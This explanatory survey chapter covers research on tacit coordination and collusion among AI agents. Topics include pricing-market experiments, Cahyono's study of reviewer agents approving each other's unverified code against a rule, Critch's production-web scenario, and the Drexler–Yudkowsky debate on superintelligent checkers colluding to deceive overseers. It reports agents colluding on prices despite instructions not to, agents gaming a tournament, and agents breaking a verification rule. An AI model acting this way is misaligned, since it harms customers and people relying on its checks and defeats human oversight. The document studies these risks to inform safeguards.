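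In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges calls the choice between such settlements a *mixed-motive coordination problem*. His example is two people who want to go to a concert together, though one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each insists on their own favourite, they end up alone. As in the button-pressing game from the first section, an agreement would hold without any threat but is difficult to reach.

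Torges argues that even very intelligent agents may fail at this, because reasonable agents can disagree about what is fair. One concert might give the pair more enjoyment in total, while the other divides it more equally. Any rule for choosing between the concerts would favour one side, so the pair would have the same disagreement about which rule to use.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a tournament and keep whichever version of the program performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The other two agents lost and accepted the result, which meant giving up on what their own users had asked for. With the payoffs in the table, a fair draw would be worth 6 to each agent on average, while a tournament that Rust is sure to win gives the others 4, which is still more than they would get by fighting.

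Agents can avoid the problem by dividing the work. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game together, those running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files. A fair division is harder to find when the agents' positions are unequal. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that language-model agents do poorly in a bargaining task when their situations differ.

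### When insisting pays

Agents that can't talk may still find a settlement if one stands out. Aharon and colleagues tested this with the Bargaining Table, a game in which a blue and an orange player each have a square on a board with several discs. Each player separately assigns every disc to blue or orange. If they agree on a disc, its new owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Any division they agree on is a Nash equilibrium, and giving each disc to the player whose square is closer is a natural focal point.

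The table shows total payoffs over ten games. The people's choices come from an earlier study.

| Blue player | Orange player | Blue's payoff | Orange's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-oss, an OpenAI model | Person | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| Program that gives each disc to the nearest player | Person | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| Program that claims every disc | Person | 37.5 | −11.1 |
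| Program that claims every disc | Program that claims every disc | −20.8 | −20.8 |

GPT-oss did better with people than people did with one another, and its results were close to those of the program that follows the focal point. A program that claims everything earns even more, but only because people let it have some of the discs, and two such programs paired with each other both lose. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulated version of the concert problem. Agents modelled on human behaviour got their preferred outcome against learning agents that adapted to them, but two of these stubborn agents paired with each other earned nothing.

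Copies of one model are especially prone to this risk, since if one insists, the others probably will too. But a shared rule would solve their problem just as reliably. If all three programming agents gave way to whichever language comes first alphabetically, they would settle on Go without exchanging a message.

### Focal points for models and people

Aharon and colleagues also gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instructions, players had to simply pick an option, guess what a partner would pick, or coordinate with a partner. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement scores 5.

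| City and instruction | People | Meta's Llama models | Alibaba's Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more often when they were trying to. The models agreed almost as often when they had no reason to agree as when they were trying to, so most of their success seems to come from their similarity to each other rather than from anticipating a partner. People clearly outperformed the models on the Nottingham questions when Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families.

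The models did worst where the focal point depended on common sense or culture. Among five times in the week, most people trying to match a partner chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, but the models tended to take the first option listed, which didn't help because the researchers had shuffled the order. Among five prizes, people chose money and the models most often chose chocolate. Among the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979, the only prime number.

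Telling the models to consider what people in that city would choose raised their scores to the human level or above. More reasoning did not help, and GPT-oss often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option.

Focal points that work among copies of one model may also fail with people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed GPT-oss's answers to the coordination questions with people's, the score was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham than with people's answers alone.

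### When copies need to differ

Similarity is a disadvantage when agents do better by making different choices. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested both matching and differing with 16 models and 301 people. Players named any city, colour or flower, for example, and received rewards for giving a valid answer, for matching another player, or for differing from one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

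| Reward | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models responded to the reward, but when they were supposed to differ, copies of the same model still collided almost seven times as often as people did. In the extreme case, two copies that always give the same answer to the same prompt can never differ. Pairing different models cut collisions to 9%, although mixing models from different vendors made no clear overall difference to profits in Lee's pricing markets.

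Anthropic also saw collisions in its own experiments, where the agents' similarity made them act alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch with the same name. In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, all the agents adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which left each with a lower reward than if they had all cooperated.

In the most dramatic failure, the agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests. The agents' similarity may not be the only cause. An agent that asks once a minute will rarely get a place if all the others ask 30 times a second, so even very different agents might have flooded the system.

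Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, give a cleaner example. Nine agents, each with one job left, had to choose between server A, which could complete six jobs, and server B, which could complete two. Server A had just recovered from a failure, and all the agents saw a record of one successful job there. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 and also knew that a recovery would last, all nine chose A in every group, so each group completed six jobs when eight were possible.

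This pattern is not a Nash equilibrium. Each of the nine agents had a 67% chance of success at A, but any one of them would have been certain to succeed by moving to B alone. If all nine had moved, however, they would have completed only two jobs. In a test where both servers worked throughout, 16 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna moved together in almost exactly this way. All 16 chose A, the ten that failed there all moved to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. They needed four rounds, but could have finished in two if they had split up well between the servers.

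Small differences between agents can be enough to make them act differently. Ezaki and colleagues added an unexplained number to each agent's instructions. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out more and completed more jobs when the numbers within a group differed than when they were all the same. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments because they will have different backgrounds, but still to behave more alike than people would.

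Agents could also choose at random. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents decide in each round whether to use a resource with room for one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%, though the comparison was not fully controlled. If each agent had tossed a coin weighted to match the capacity, the rate would have been 26% or 31%, depending on the group.

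Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, warns that a mix of models can make overload worse when a resource is very scarce. But the identical agents that did best in his comparison acted on independent, weighted coin tosses, while identical agents that learned from experience did worst. The language models he used were also very small and several years old.

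## Experiments on what prevents or ends coordination

Mixing models from different vendors had no clear effect on profits in Lee's pricing markets, but rival sellers can also differ in other ways, such as how much weight they give future profit or how much information they have about each other's prices. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences by starting with two identical sellers and changing one condition in each new experiment.

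The agents ran on an open-source DeepSeek reasoning model and competed as sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market, where two sellers would charge 1.47 under competition and 1.92 as a monopoly. Their instructions included the unit cost and a discount factor, but not the demand formula. The discount factor was 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. Each agent normally saw up to 100 rounds of its own results and its rivals' prices. A run stopped once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The table shows averages over ten runs per condition, or the lowest price in round 1,000 where prices never settled.

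| Sellers | Price | Rise over 1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One sees its rival's prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Patient agent and Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
| Patient agent and Q-learner that still learns | 1.58 | 8% | Never |
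| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | Never |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

### The less patient seller sets the limit

In Keppo and colleagues' model, a high price lasts only if both sellers are patient enough, because either can end it by undercutting. A very patient seller can't make up for an impatient rival. Take the linear market from the first section, with a competitive price of 6 and a monopoly price of 8. If a deviator drops to 6 and competition then lasts forever, the critical discount factor for a shared price p is

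(p − 6) ÷ 4

A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep to any price up to 8. If its rival's discount factor is 0.4, the highest price that both will keep to is 7.6. If the rival's is 0, no price above 6 will last.

The experiment only partly fits this prediction. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one lowered the price from 1.80 to 1.62, but the model predicts 1.47. The threat of retaliation can't explain why the price stayed 10% above the prediction, because the impatient agent counts only current profit.

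Strategic complements could explain it. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. Under the market's demand formula, a seller that commits to a price and lets its rival choose the most profitable reply should charge about 1.64. The patient agent charged almost exactly that, whether or not it had calculated this price. The impatient agent could have earned about 1% more by charging 1.55. The patient agent earned about 0.26 per round and the impatient one 0.30, compared with 0.22 each under competition. As in Lee's markets, both sellers gained, but the one with the higher price gained less.

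### A threat needs sight of the rival

Whether a seller is tempted to undercut depends on how often its rival would notice. In the linear market, a seller needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep its price at 8 if its rival always notices undercutting, and at least 0.8 if the rival notices a quarter of the time. If the rival never notices, no discount factor below 1 is enough. The better-informed seller is therefore the one tempted to undercut, because its rival can't credibly threaten to punish undercutting it doesn't see.

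In the experiment, one agent saw its rival's past prices, while the other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. In the run described in detail, the less informed agent kept its price at 1.60. The informed agent tried 1.65, but its rival didn't follow, and it eventually settled at 1.55, close to the most profitable reply of 1.53.

The missing threat may be only part of the reason. An agent can't follow a rival's price rises if it can't see them, so the informed agent had little to gain from raising its price first. Visible prices don't always help sellers. Bichler and colleagues found competitive prices in markets where agents could see their rivals' prices but received only summaries of the price history.

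### Lower prices with higher profits

Keppo and colleagues repeated these tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient agents settled at a price of 2.31, 57% above the competitive level. Prices were 36% above that level with unequal patience and 42% above it with unequal data, so both differences again lowered prices.

But 2.31 is also far above the monopoly price, and sellers lose so many customers at that price that their profits suffer. If both sellers charge the average price for their condition, the collusion index is only 0.14 for two patient agents, compared with 0.96 for agents with unequal patience and 0.83 for agents with unequal data. The differences between the agents helped customers a little but brought the sellers much closer to the monopoly profit.

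A plain instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents with this instruction charged 1.04, barely above their unit cost of 1, and earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. Few firms would choose to earn so little, and the instruction doesn't work on every model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents running on DeepSeek-R1 still colluded despite instructions in their prompts not to. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' written ban on market division also had almost no effect.

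### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues measured their reported price rises of 36%, 11% and 3% against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. In this market, additional sellers lower the competitive price and raise the monopoly price, so the 3% rise with five sellers does not show that collusion almost disappeared. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) gives competitive and monopoly prices of about 1.37 and 2.00 for three sellers, and Lee gives 1.33 and 2.05 for four. The same formula gives 1.31 and 2.10 for five. The next table uses these benchmarks and assumes that all sellers charge the same price.

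| Sellers | Price | Rise as reported | Rise over the competitive price for that number | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

When there were three sellers, they charged the monopoly price. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers, but much less than the reported rises suggest. The index for four sellers is almost the same as the 0.56 that Calvano and colleagues found for four Q-learners. The index for five sellers was probably above 0.36, because that figure is based on 1.51, the lowest price any of them charged in the last round.

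The decline probably occurred because the sellers had trouble finding a price that all of them would accept. A lack of patience can't explain it, because five sellers in this market need a discount factor of only about 0.62 to hold the monopoly price under the threat of permanent competition, and their instructions specified 0.95. The test for settled prices also becomes stricter as the number of sellers grows, because it fails if any two sellers' prices differ by more than 5%.

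### A larger and a smaller model

Model size made little difference to the price. A pair of agents with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters settled at 1.78, compared with 1.80 for two agents with 32 billion each, although the mixed pair took more than twice as long. This is consistent with the theory, since a smaller model can have the same discount factor and be given the same prices.

Keppo and colleagues attribute the high price to leader and follower roles. In the run they describe in detail, the larger agent held its price fairly steady, averaging 1.82 over the first 344 rounds. The smaller agent experimented more and averaged 1.89, but gradually moved towards the larger agent's price. Once the smaller agent's price was staying between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger agent dropped its own to 1.75. A steady price gives the other seller a target, so two agents can coordinate even if only one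 is good at it.

At prices of 1.75 and 1.80, the larger agent earns 0.34 per round and the smaller one 0.30. Leading was profitable here because the leader ended up with the lower price, whereas Gemini usually kept the higher price in Lee's markets. This account of the agents' roles is based on one run and partly on their written reasoning.

### Why other large or mixed markets kept prices high

Four sellers can collude more than Keppo and colleagues' agents did. In Lee's four-seller markets, the collusion index was above 0.7 when all the sellers used Claude, all used Gemini, or some used each, but it was close to zero when the market included models from all four vendors.

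The choice of model may matter more than the number of sellers, at least in small markets. In the three-seller markets of *Faithful yet Collusive*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds, Mistral 7B stayed near the competitive price, and Qwen-2.5 32B cut its price to cost. Keppo and colleagues used a version of Qwen-2.5 32B that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning, and three copies of it charged the monopoly price. The extra training could explain the difference, but so could the instructions, and the trajectories in *Faithful yet Collusive* come from single runs.

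Keppo's and Lee's experiments also differ in design. Keppo and colleagues' agents reasoned at length before each price and could look back 100 rounds, while Lee's used as little reasoning as their vendors allowed and could look back only 20. Agents that think longer and remember more may keep testing new prices, which makes it harder for four of them to settle. Agents that stop adjusting early may remain at a high opening price. Length matters too, since Lee's markets always ended after 200 rounds, while Keppo's four-seller markets took 542 rounds on average to settle. Running the same model under both designs could separate these explanations.

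The results on mixed vendors are consistent with those on patience and data, because Lee's sellers ran on different models but had the same instructions and saw the same prices. A market in which one vendor's agent maximises this week's sales and another's maximises profit over five years would be closer to Keppo's test.

### Q-learners with a new partner

The only two-seller markets that never settled on a price were those that paired a language model with a Q-learner. Keppo and colleagues say this happened because the Q-learner couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But the Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner, and the change of partner alone might have kept the market from settling.

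Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learners in separate runs that differed only in their random numbers, then swapped their partners. The collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.87 during training, but the new pairs earned only competitive profits on average. More play without further learning didn't restore the high profits. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* found a similar drop with 1,024 trained pairs, from 0.67 to 0.13 on a price-based index.

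Two pairs of programs may settle on the same high price but respond differently when something disturbs it. If the pairs swap partners, prices soon reach combinations for which neither program in a new pair has learned a suitable response to the other.

High profits can return if the programs resume learning. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Calvano and colleagues' re-matched programs needed tens of thousands of periods to coordinate again. Keppo's Q-learner had at most 1,000 rounds with its new partner, so the experiment can't show whether a Q-learner and a language model would eventually learn to collude.

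Eschenbaum and colleagues also made collusion survive a change of partner by giving each program only its own last price as input. These programs reached high profits in only some of the cost settings, but where they did, they earned almost as much with a new partner. They couldn't respond to a rival's price, so their collusion didn't depend on price wars learned with a particular partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms.

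### Pairs that approve each other's work

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether coordination is harder to end when language-model agents keep a written record of their experience and reread it before acting. In each episode, two agents checked separate pieces of code and then approved or rejected each other's work. A rule allowed approval only after an agent had read the other's complete log, but the log was always too long to send, so rejection was the only verdict that followed the rule.

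Each correct verdict earned 10 points for the agent that gave it and 10 for the agent whose work it concerned. Approval was usually correct, so both agents earned more by breaking the rule, which harmed anyone relying on their checks. This is only partly tacit coordination because, although each agent's approval helps the other, an agent gains by approving whether or not the other does. Some pairs also agreed explicitly to approve, including five of the 15 Gemini pairs and four of the 15 DeepSeek pairs.

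Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had approved in two episodes, then resumed it under different conditions. All the comparisons therefore start from the same histories, 15 for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents approved in the next four or five episodes.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
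| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for each unverified approval | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
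| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In pairs that had never received a reward, the two agents never both approved. The reward was therefore necessary to start the pattern, but not to keep it going. Whether the pattern continues without the reward may depend on the task. In a smaller test with database searches instead of code, both agents in GPT-6 Luna pairs approved in only one of 25 episodes after a notice that the reward had stopped.

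The 10-point penalty was too small to make mutual approval unattractive. When both agents' work is correct, each earns nothing if both reject and 20 points if both approve, or 10 after the penalty. The audit message carried no further penalty but named the violation, and this greatly reduced approval by GPT-6 Luna.

### One agent leaves

Replacing an agent ended mutual approval only if the reward had stopped. Even then, the remaining agent approved unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini, while the new agents never did. Telling GPT-6 Luna about the replacement made no difference.

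Mutual approval often returned while the reward continued. With GPT-6 Luna, it occurred at least twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with one experienced agent and in 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. With Gemini, it did so in 13 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. DeepSeek pairs approved so readily that experience made no difference. Mutual approval also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer used a different model.

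The experienced agent didn't necessarily teach the newcomer to approve. Gemini was the only model whose newcomers approved clearly more often than agents in entirely new pairs. With GPT-6 Luna, mutual approval may have returned sooner because only one agent still had to learn.

The comparison with Q-learners is imperfect because a Q-learner's high price depends on how its partner responds, while approving earns an agent the same reward with any partner. Cahyono's results show that a language-model agent can keep a learned habit with a new partner, but a habit of charging high prices might not last against a rival that undercuts them.

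### Memory and the original cause

Wiping both agents' memories ended mutual approval in every pair, but deleting only part of the record often did not. After the old messages between the agents were deleted, mutual approval stopped completely in GPT-6 Luna pairs but still occurred in 45% of episodes for Gemini pairs and in every episode for DeepSeek pairs.

A small test with five GPT-6 Luna pairs suggests that the agents need to remember rewarded episodes to keep coordinating after the reward stops. When they could remember only the last five episodes, both agents approved 24% of the time in the first five episodes after the reward stopped, and never in the next five. With their full history, both approved 72% of the time throughout. The pairs with short memory stopped coordinating as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, even though they could still remember recent approvals.

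Cahyono also removed the original cause by letting the agents send complete logs. One agent in each pair then received faulty work. Agents with a history of mutual approval accepted it in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6 Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it. This change worked without a penalty because an agent could now follow the rule and still earn the full reward. Sellers in a pricing market differ because they coordinate to earn the high profit itself.

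Cahyono also tried replacing sellers, in a small pricing experiment that gave GPT-6 Luna the instructions from Fish and colleagues. High prices formed in three of five markets, and Cahyono followed each of these for another ten periods. With the original sellers, both prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 periods. They did so in nine periods with one new seller and in one period with two new sellers. But replacing sellers didn't restore competition, because the newcomers opened above the monopoly price.

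## Whole economies of automated firms: Critch's production web and Drexler's case against collusion

Each case so far involved a single market, job board or shared server. Some researchers expect similar pressures to act across a whole economy, where they could leave people with little control over what firms produce. Nobody can test this by experiment, so the evidence consists of scenarios, arguments about incentives and some arithmetic. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that automated firms could take control away from people without anyone planning it. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that a large and varied collection of AI systems would struggle to collude against people, even if no individual system could be trusted.

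### How the production web forms

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells the story in several versions. In the main one, technology companies sell software that recommends profitable decisions to managers. The managers find the software can direct their staff almost entirely by itself. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry automates, sometimes up to the chief executive.

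The most automated companies negotiate faster and handle more deals, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities, together with robot-run factories, eventually supply everything the other automated companies need. Critch calls this self-contained network the *production web*. One of its firms develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software, and within a few years most of the firms have no human workers. The firms also switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and this leaves auditors with little to examine.

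People see little harm at first because goods are cheap and plentiful. That also makes the firms hard to challenge in court, since antitrust policy focuses mainly on harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them. Production gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

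Competition and trade both push firms to automate in this story. Firms fear losing customers to faster rivals, but competing this way may leave all of them no better off than before. Trade gives them a mutual benefit. In a hypothetical deal, automation could cut each side's work from ten hours by people to one hour by software.

| Who handles the deal | Hours per deal | Deals in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
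| People on both sides | 20 | 50 |
| People on one side, software on the other | 11 | 91 |
| Software on both sides | 2 | 500 |

A firm that automates gains 41 deals if its partner still relies on people, and 409 if its partner has already automated. The two firms' decisions to automate are therefore strong strategic complements. The deals are explicit agreements, but the firms don't have to agree to automate, so that part is tacit coordination.

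### Why replacing one firm changes little

Critch's central claim is that the process would survive the loss of any one participant. He calls it a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

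In one alternative version of the story, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or lose influence. In a much faster version, organisations made up only of software take over most of the economy within about a year. Three of them explicitly agree to divide the planet among themselves to avoid fighting, which is a form of market division.

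Critch wrote all these versions to end in extinction, so their similarity is not evidence about a real economy, though the versions do clarify his claim. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than the particular firms do. If a role stays profitable, another firm can take the place of one that is closed.

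The Q-learning programs lost their high prices with new partners because each had learned how to respond to one particular rival. A new firm can join the production web without such a history if it has lower costs or faster service than the firm it replaces. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps favouring faster production, whoever provides it. He therefore recommends both reducing that pressure and giving each AI system a strong preference against marginalising people.

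### Would faithful systems let people steer?

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), objected in the comments on the post that the story leaves out the owners. He argued that a program that serves its shareholders faithfully can automate everything, trade with other automated firms, grow as fast as its rivals, and then use the proceeds as the shareholders wish. If food or oxygen runs short, it should work as hard to secure them as other programs do to secure electricity for factories. Christiano asked which decisions such a program would make as its company stopped benefiting people. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also thought the programs in the story were simply failing to serve their owners.

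Critch replied with an example in which a program runs a company and regularly checks with the board that its decisions match what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the program to act without meeting first. The program may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all companies keep the meetings, but the boards fail to agree to do so. Critch points to antitrust law as an obstacle. The rules that protect customers from price-fixing could also prevent companies from agreeing to slow down.

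Christiano considers a program that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they really want a standard example of misalignment. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warns against rounding a high degree up to perfection, since 0.9999 is very close to 1 but multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Their dispute is therefore partly about what "alignment" means and partly about how much a firm must give up to keep serving people.

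Christiano thinks the cost is very low. Suppose that owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. He estimates that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the reinvestment rate, the fraction of the original share that remains is

10,000^(own rate ÷ 0.99 − 1)

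An owner who reinvests 95% keeps 69% of the original share, so the loss is closer to a third and Christiano's case is slightly stronger than he claimed. But the result depends heavily on how much people need to spend. An owner who reinvests 80% keeps 17% of the original share, and one who reinvests half keeps 1%.

Critch accepts that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He worries about the early years, when the easiest way to gain influence may be to copy or invest in firms that care only about growth. Christiano asked why those firms would be ahead, and why they would help one another. An American manufacturer has no reason to give its methods to a Chinese one just because both want to produce more, since a firm that gave its methods away would lose to one that sold them.

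This is a good objection to the idea that production-minded firms would form a bloc. The firms might still prefer one another as partners because automated firms complete deals faster (see the table above). Neither side has shown whether that preference would be strong enough to exclude people.

Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that governments could stop the process. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced over $54 trillion of the world's annual output of about $130 trillion. If honest AI advisers warned these governments of extinction, a few leaders would have the power and the motive to agree on limits. Critch still put the chance of extinction through such a race between cultures at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a single system taking over the world.

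### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to culture and government. It notes that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Wages have long made up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, people lose much of their influence, even if they can still vote and choose what to buy. Some oil-rich states already show a weaker version of this effect. They rely less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them.

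This argument shows a limit of Christiano's reply, which was mainly about shareholders. A faithful program protects the interests of the people it works for, but someone who lives on wages and owns no shares may be unable to afford one once the wages stop. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the drift away from human interests can happen while every AI system successfully follows its own local instructions.

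Expectations can speed this up. If students expect software to do most accounting, fewer of them will train as accountants, and firms will spend less on training them. The resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to automate the work. Students and firms don't need to consult one another, because each responds to what the others seem likely to do.

A government could tax the profits of automated firms and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Governments could also limit AI, but the more a limit reduces firms' profits, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that adopt limits alone may fall behind.

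Even faithful systems may serve some goals better than others. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), which discusses Drexler's work, reports the worry that AI will be better at maximising profits or clicks than at vaguer tasks such as making a company act responsibly. Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar warning that Christiano had published that year. Christiano's and Critch's views are therefore closer than their exchange suggests, although Critch has since become more pessimistic. In a 2024 statement that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50%.

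Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to notice what is happening and organise against it, which could slow the process, reverse it or send countries down different paths. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off a social upheaval, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that ruin it. A commenter on Critch's post raised a related objection, that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist automation.

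Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, including strikes, boycotts, regulation and protest, but they expect automation to weaken all of these. Timing therefore matters, because a strike can slow automation only while firms still need the strikers. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measurements that would help estimate this timing, particularly the share of GDP that goes to AI and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Without such figures, neither Jedlička nor his opponents can say how much time people would have to react.

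### Collusion and other failures

The production web needs no conspiracy, so "collusion" is a poor name for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes collusion from miscoordination and conflict. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to achieve it together. They are in conflict when their goals differ and they fail to cooperate although they could all gain. They collude when they cooperate in a way that harms others. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) applies the same three categories to AI agents that negotiate copyright licences.

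In Critch's story, the boards are in conflict because none can risk slowing down alone, but their firms cooperate very well as trading partners. A regulator who looked only for collusion between the firms could miss the conflict between the boards. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes the similar point that, in systems generally, good behaviour by every component does not guarantee a good overall result.

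### Drexler's case against collusion

Drexler addresses a danger that does involve collusion. Suppose people ask one superintelligent system for a plan to make AI safe and ask others to check it. If all the systems secretly want to mislead people, the checkers could approve a harmful plan. Some researchers concluded that such checks would be useless because highly intelligent systems would inevitably collude. Drexler disagreed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and restated his case in 2022. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested superintelligence.

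Drexler proposes using many systems with different histories and opposing tasks, limiting their contact, and giving them isolated questions. One honest or rival checker may then be enough to expose a deception. If each checker independently has a 20% chance of exposing a deception, it gets past ten checkers 11% of the time and 20 checkers 1% of the time. If the checkers are copies that always reach the same verdict, it gets past any number of them 80% of the time. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that a shared failure among identical agents can look like genuine agreement.

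Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, was not persuaded. He argued that 20 systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if all of them could gain from it. They might even manage a very demanding form of tacit coordination, in which each system predicts how the others reason, without exchanging messages, and cooperates if it expects them to do the same.

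Opposing goals would prevent collusion only if the systems' interests were completely opposed. Suppose two systems can cooperate to seize control and then toss a coin for it, or expose each other and both get nothing. If control is worth 1 to the winner and the loser gets 0, cooperation is worth 0.5 to each on average, so both prefer it. If one system's gain is exactly the other's loss, the loser gets −1, so cooperation is worth 0 on average and neither has a reason to choose it. Yudkowsky doubted that developers could give AI systems exactly opposite goals.

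Drexler answered that a claim about all possible arrangements needs a much more general argument. He needs only one arrangement that works, and a system that answers a single limited question may have no long-term plan to advance. Current evidence doesn't settle the matter. The language models that Aharon and colleagues tested matched one another mostly because they were similar, and they showed little ability to anticipate a partner. But they were far weaker than the systems Yudkowsky has in mind.

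### Which conditions also stop tacit coordination

Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion fragile. They work less well against coordination that needs no agreement.

| Condition | How it hinders deliberate collusion | Does it also hinder tacit coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents | More agents have to take part | Sometimes |
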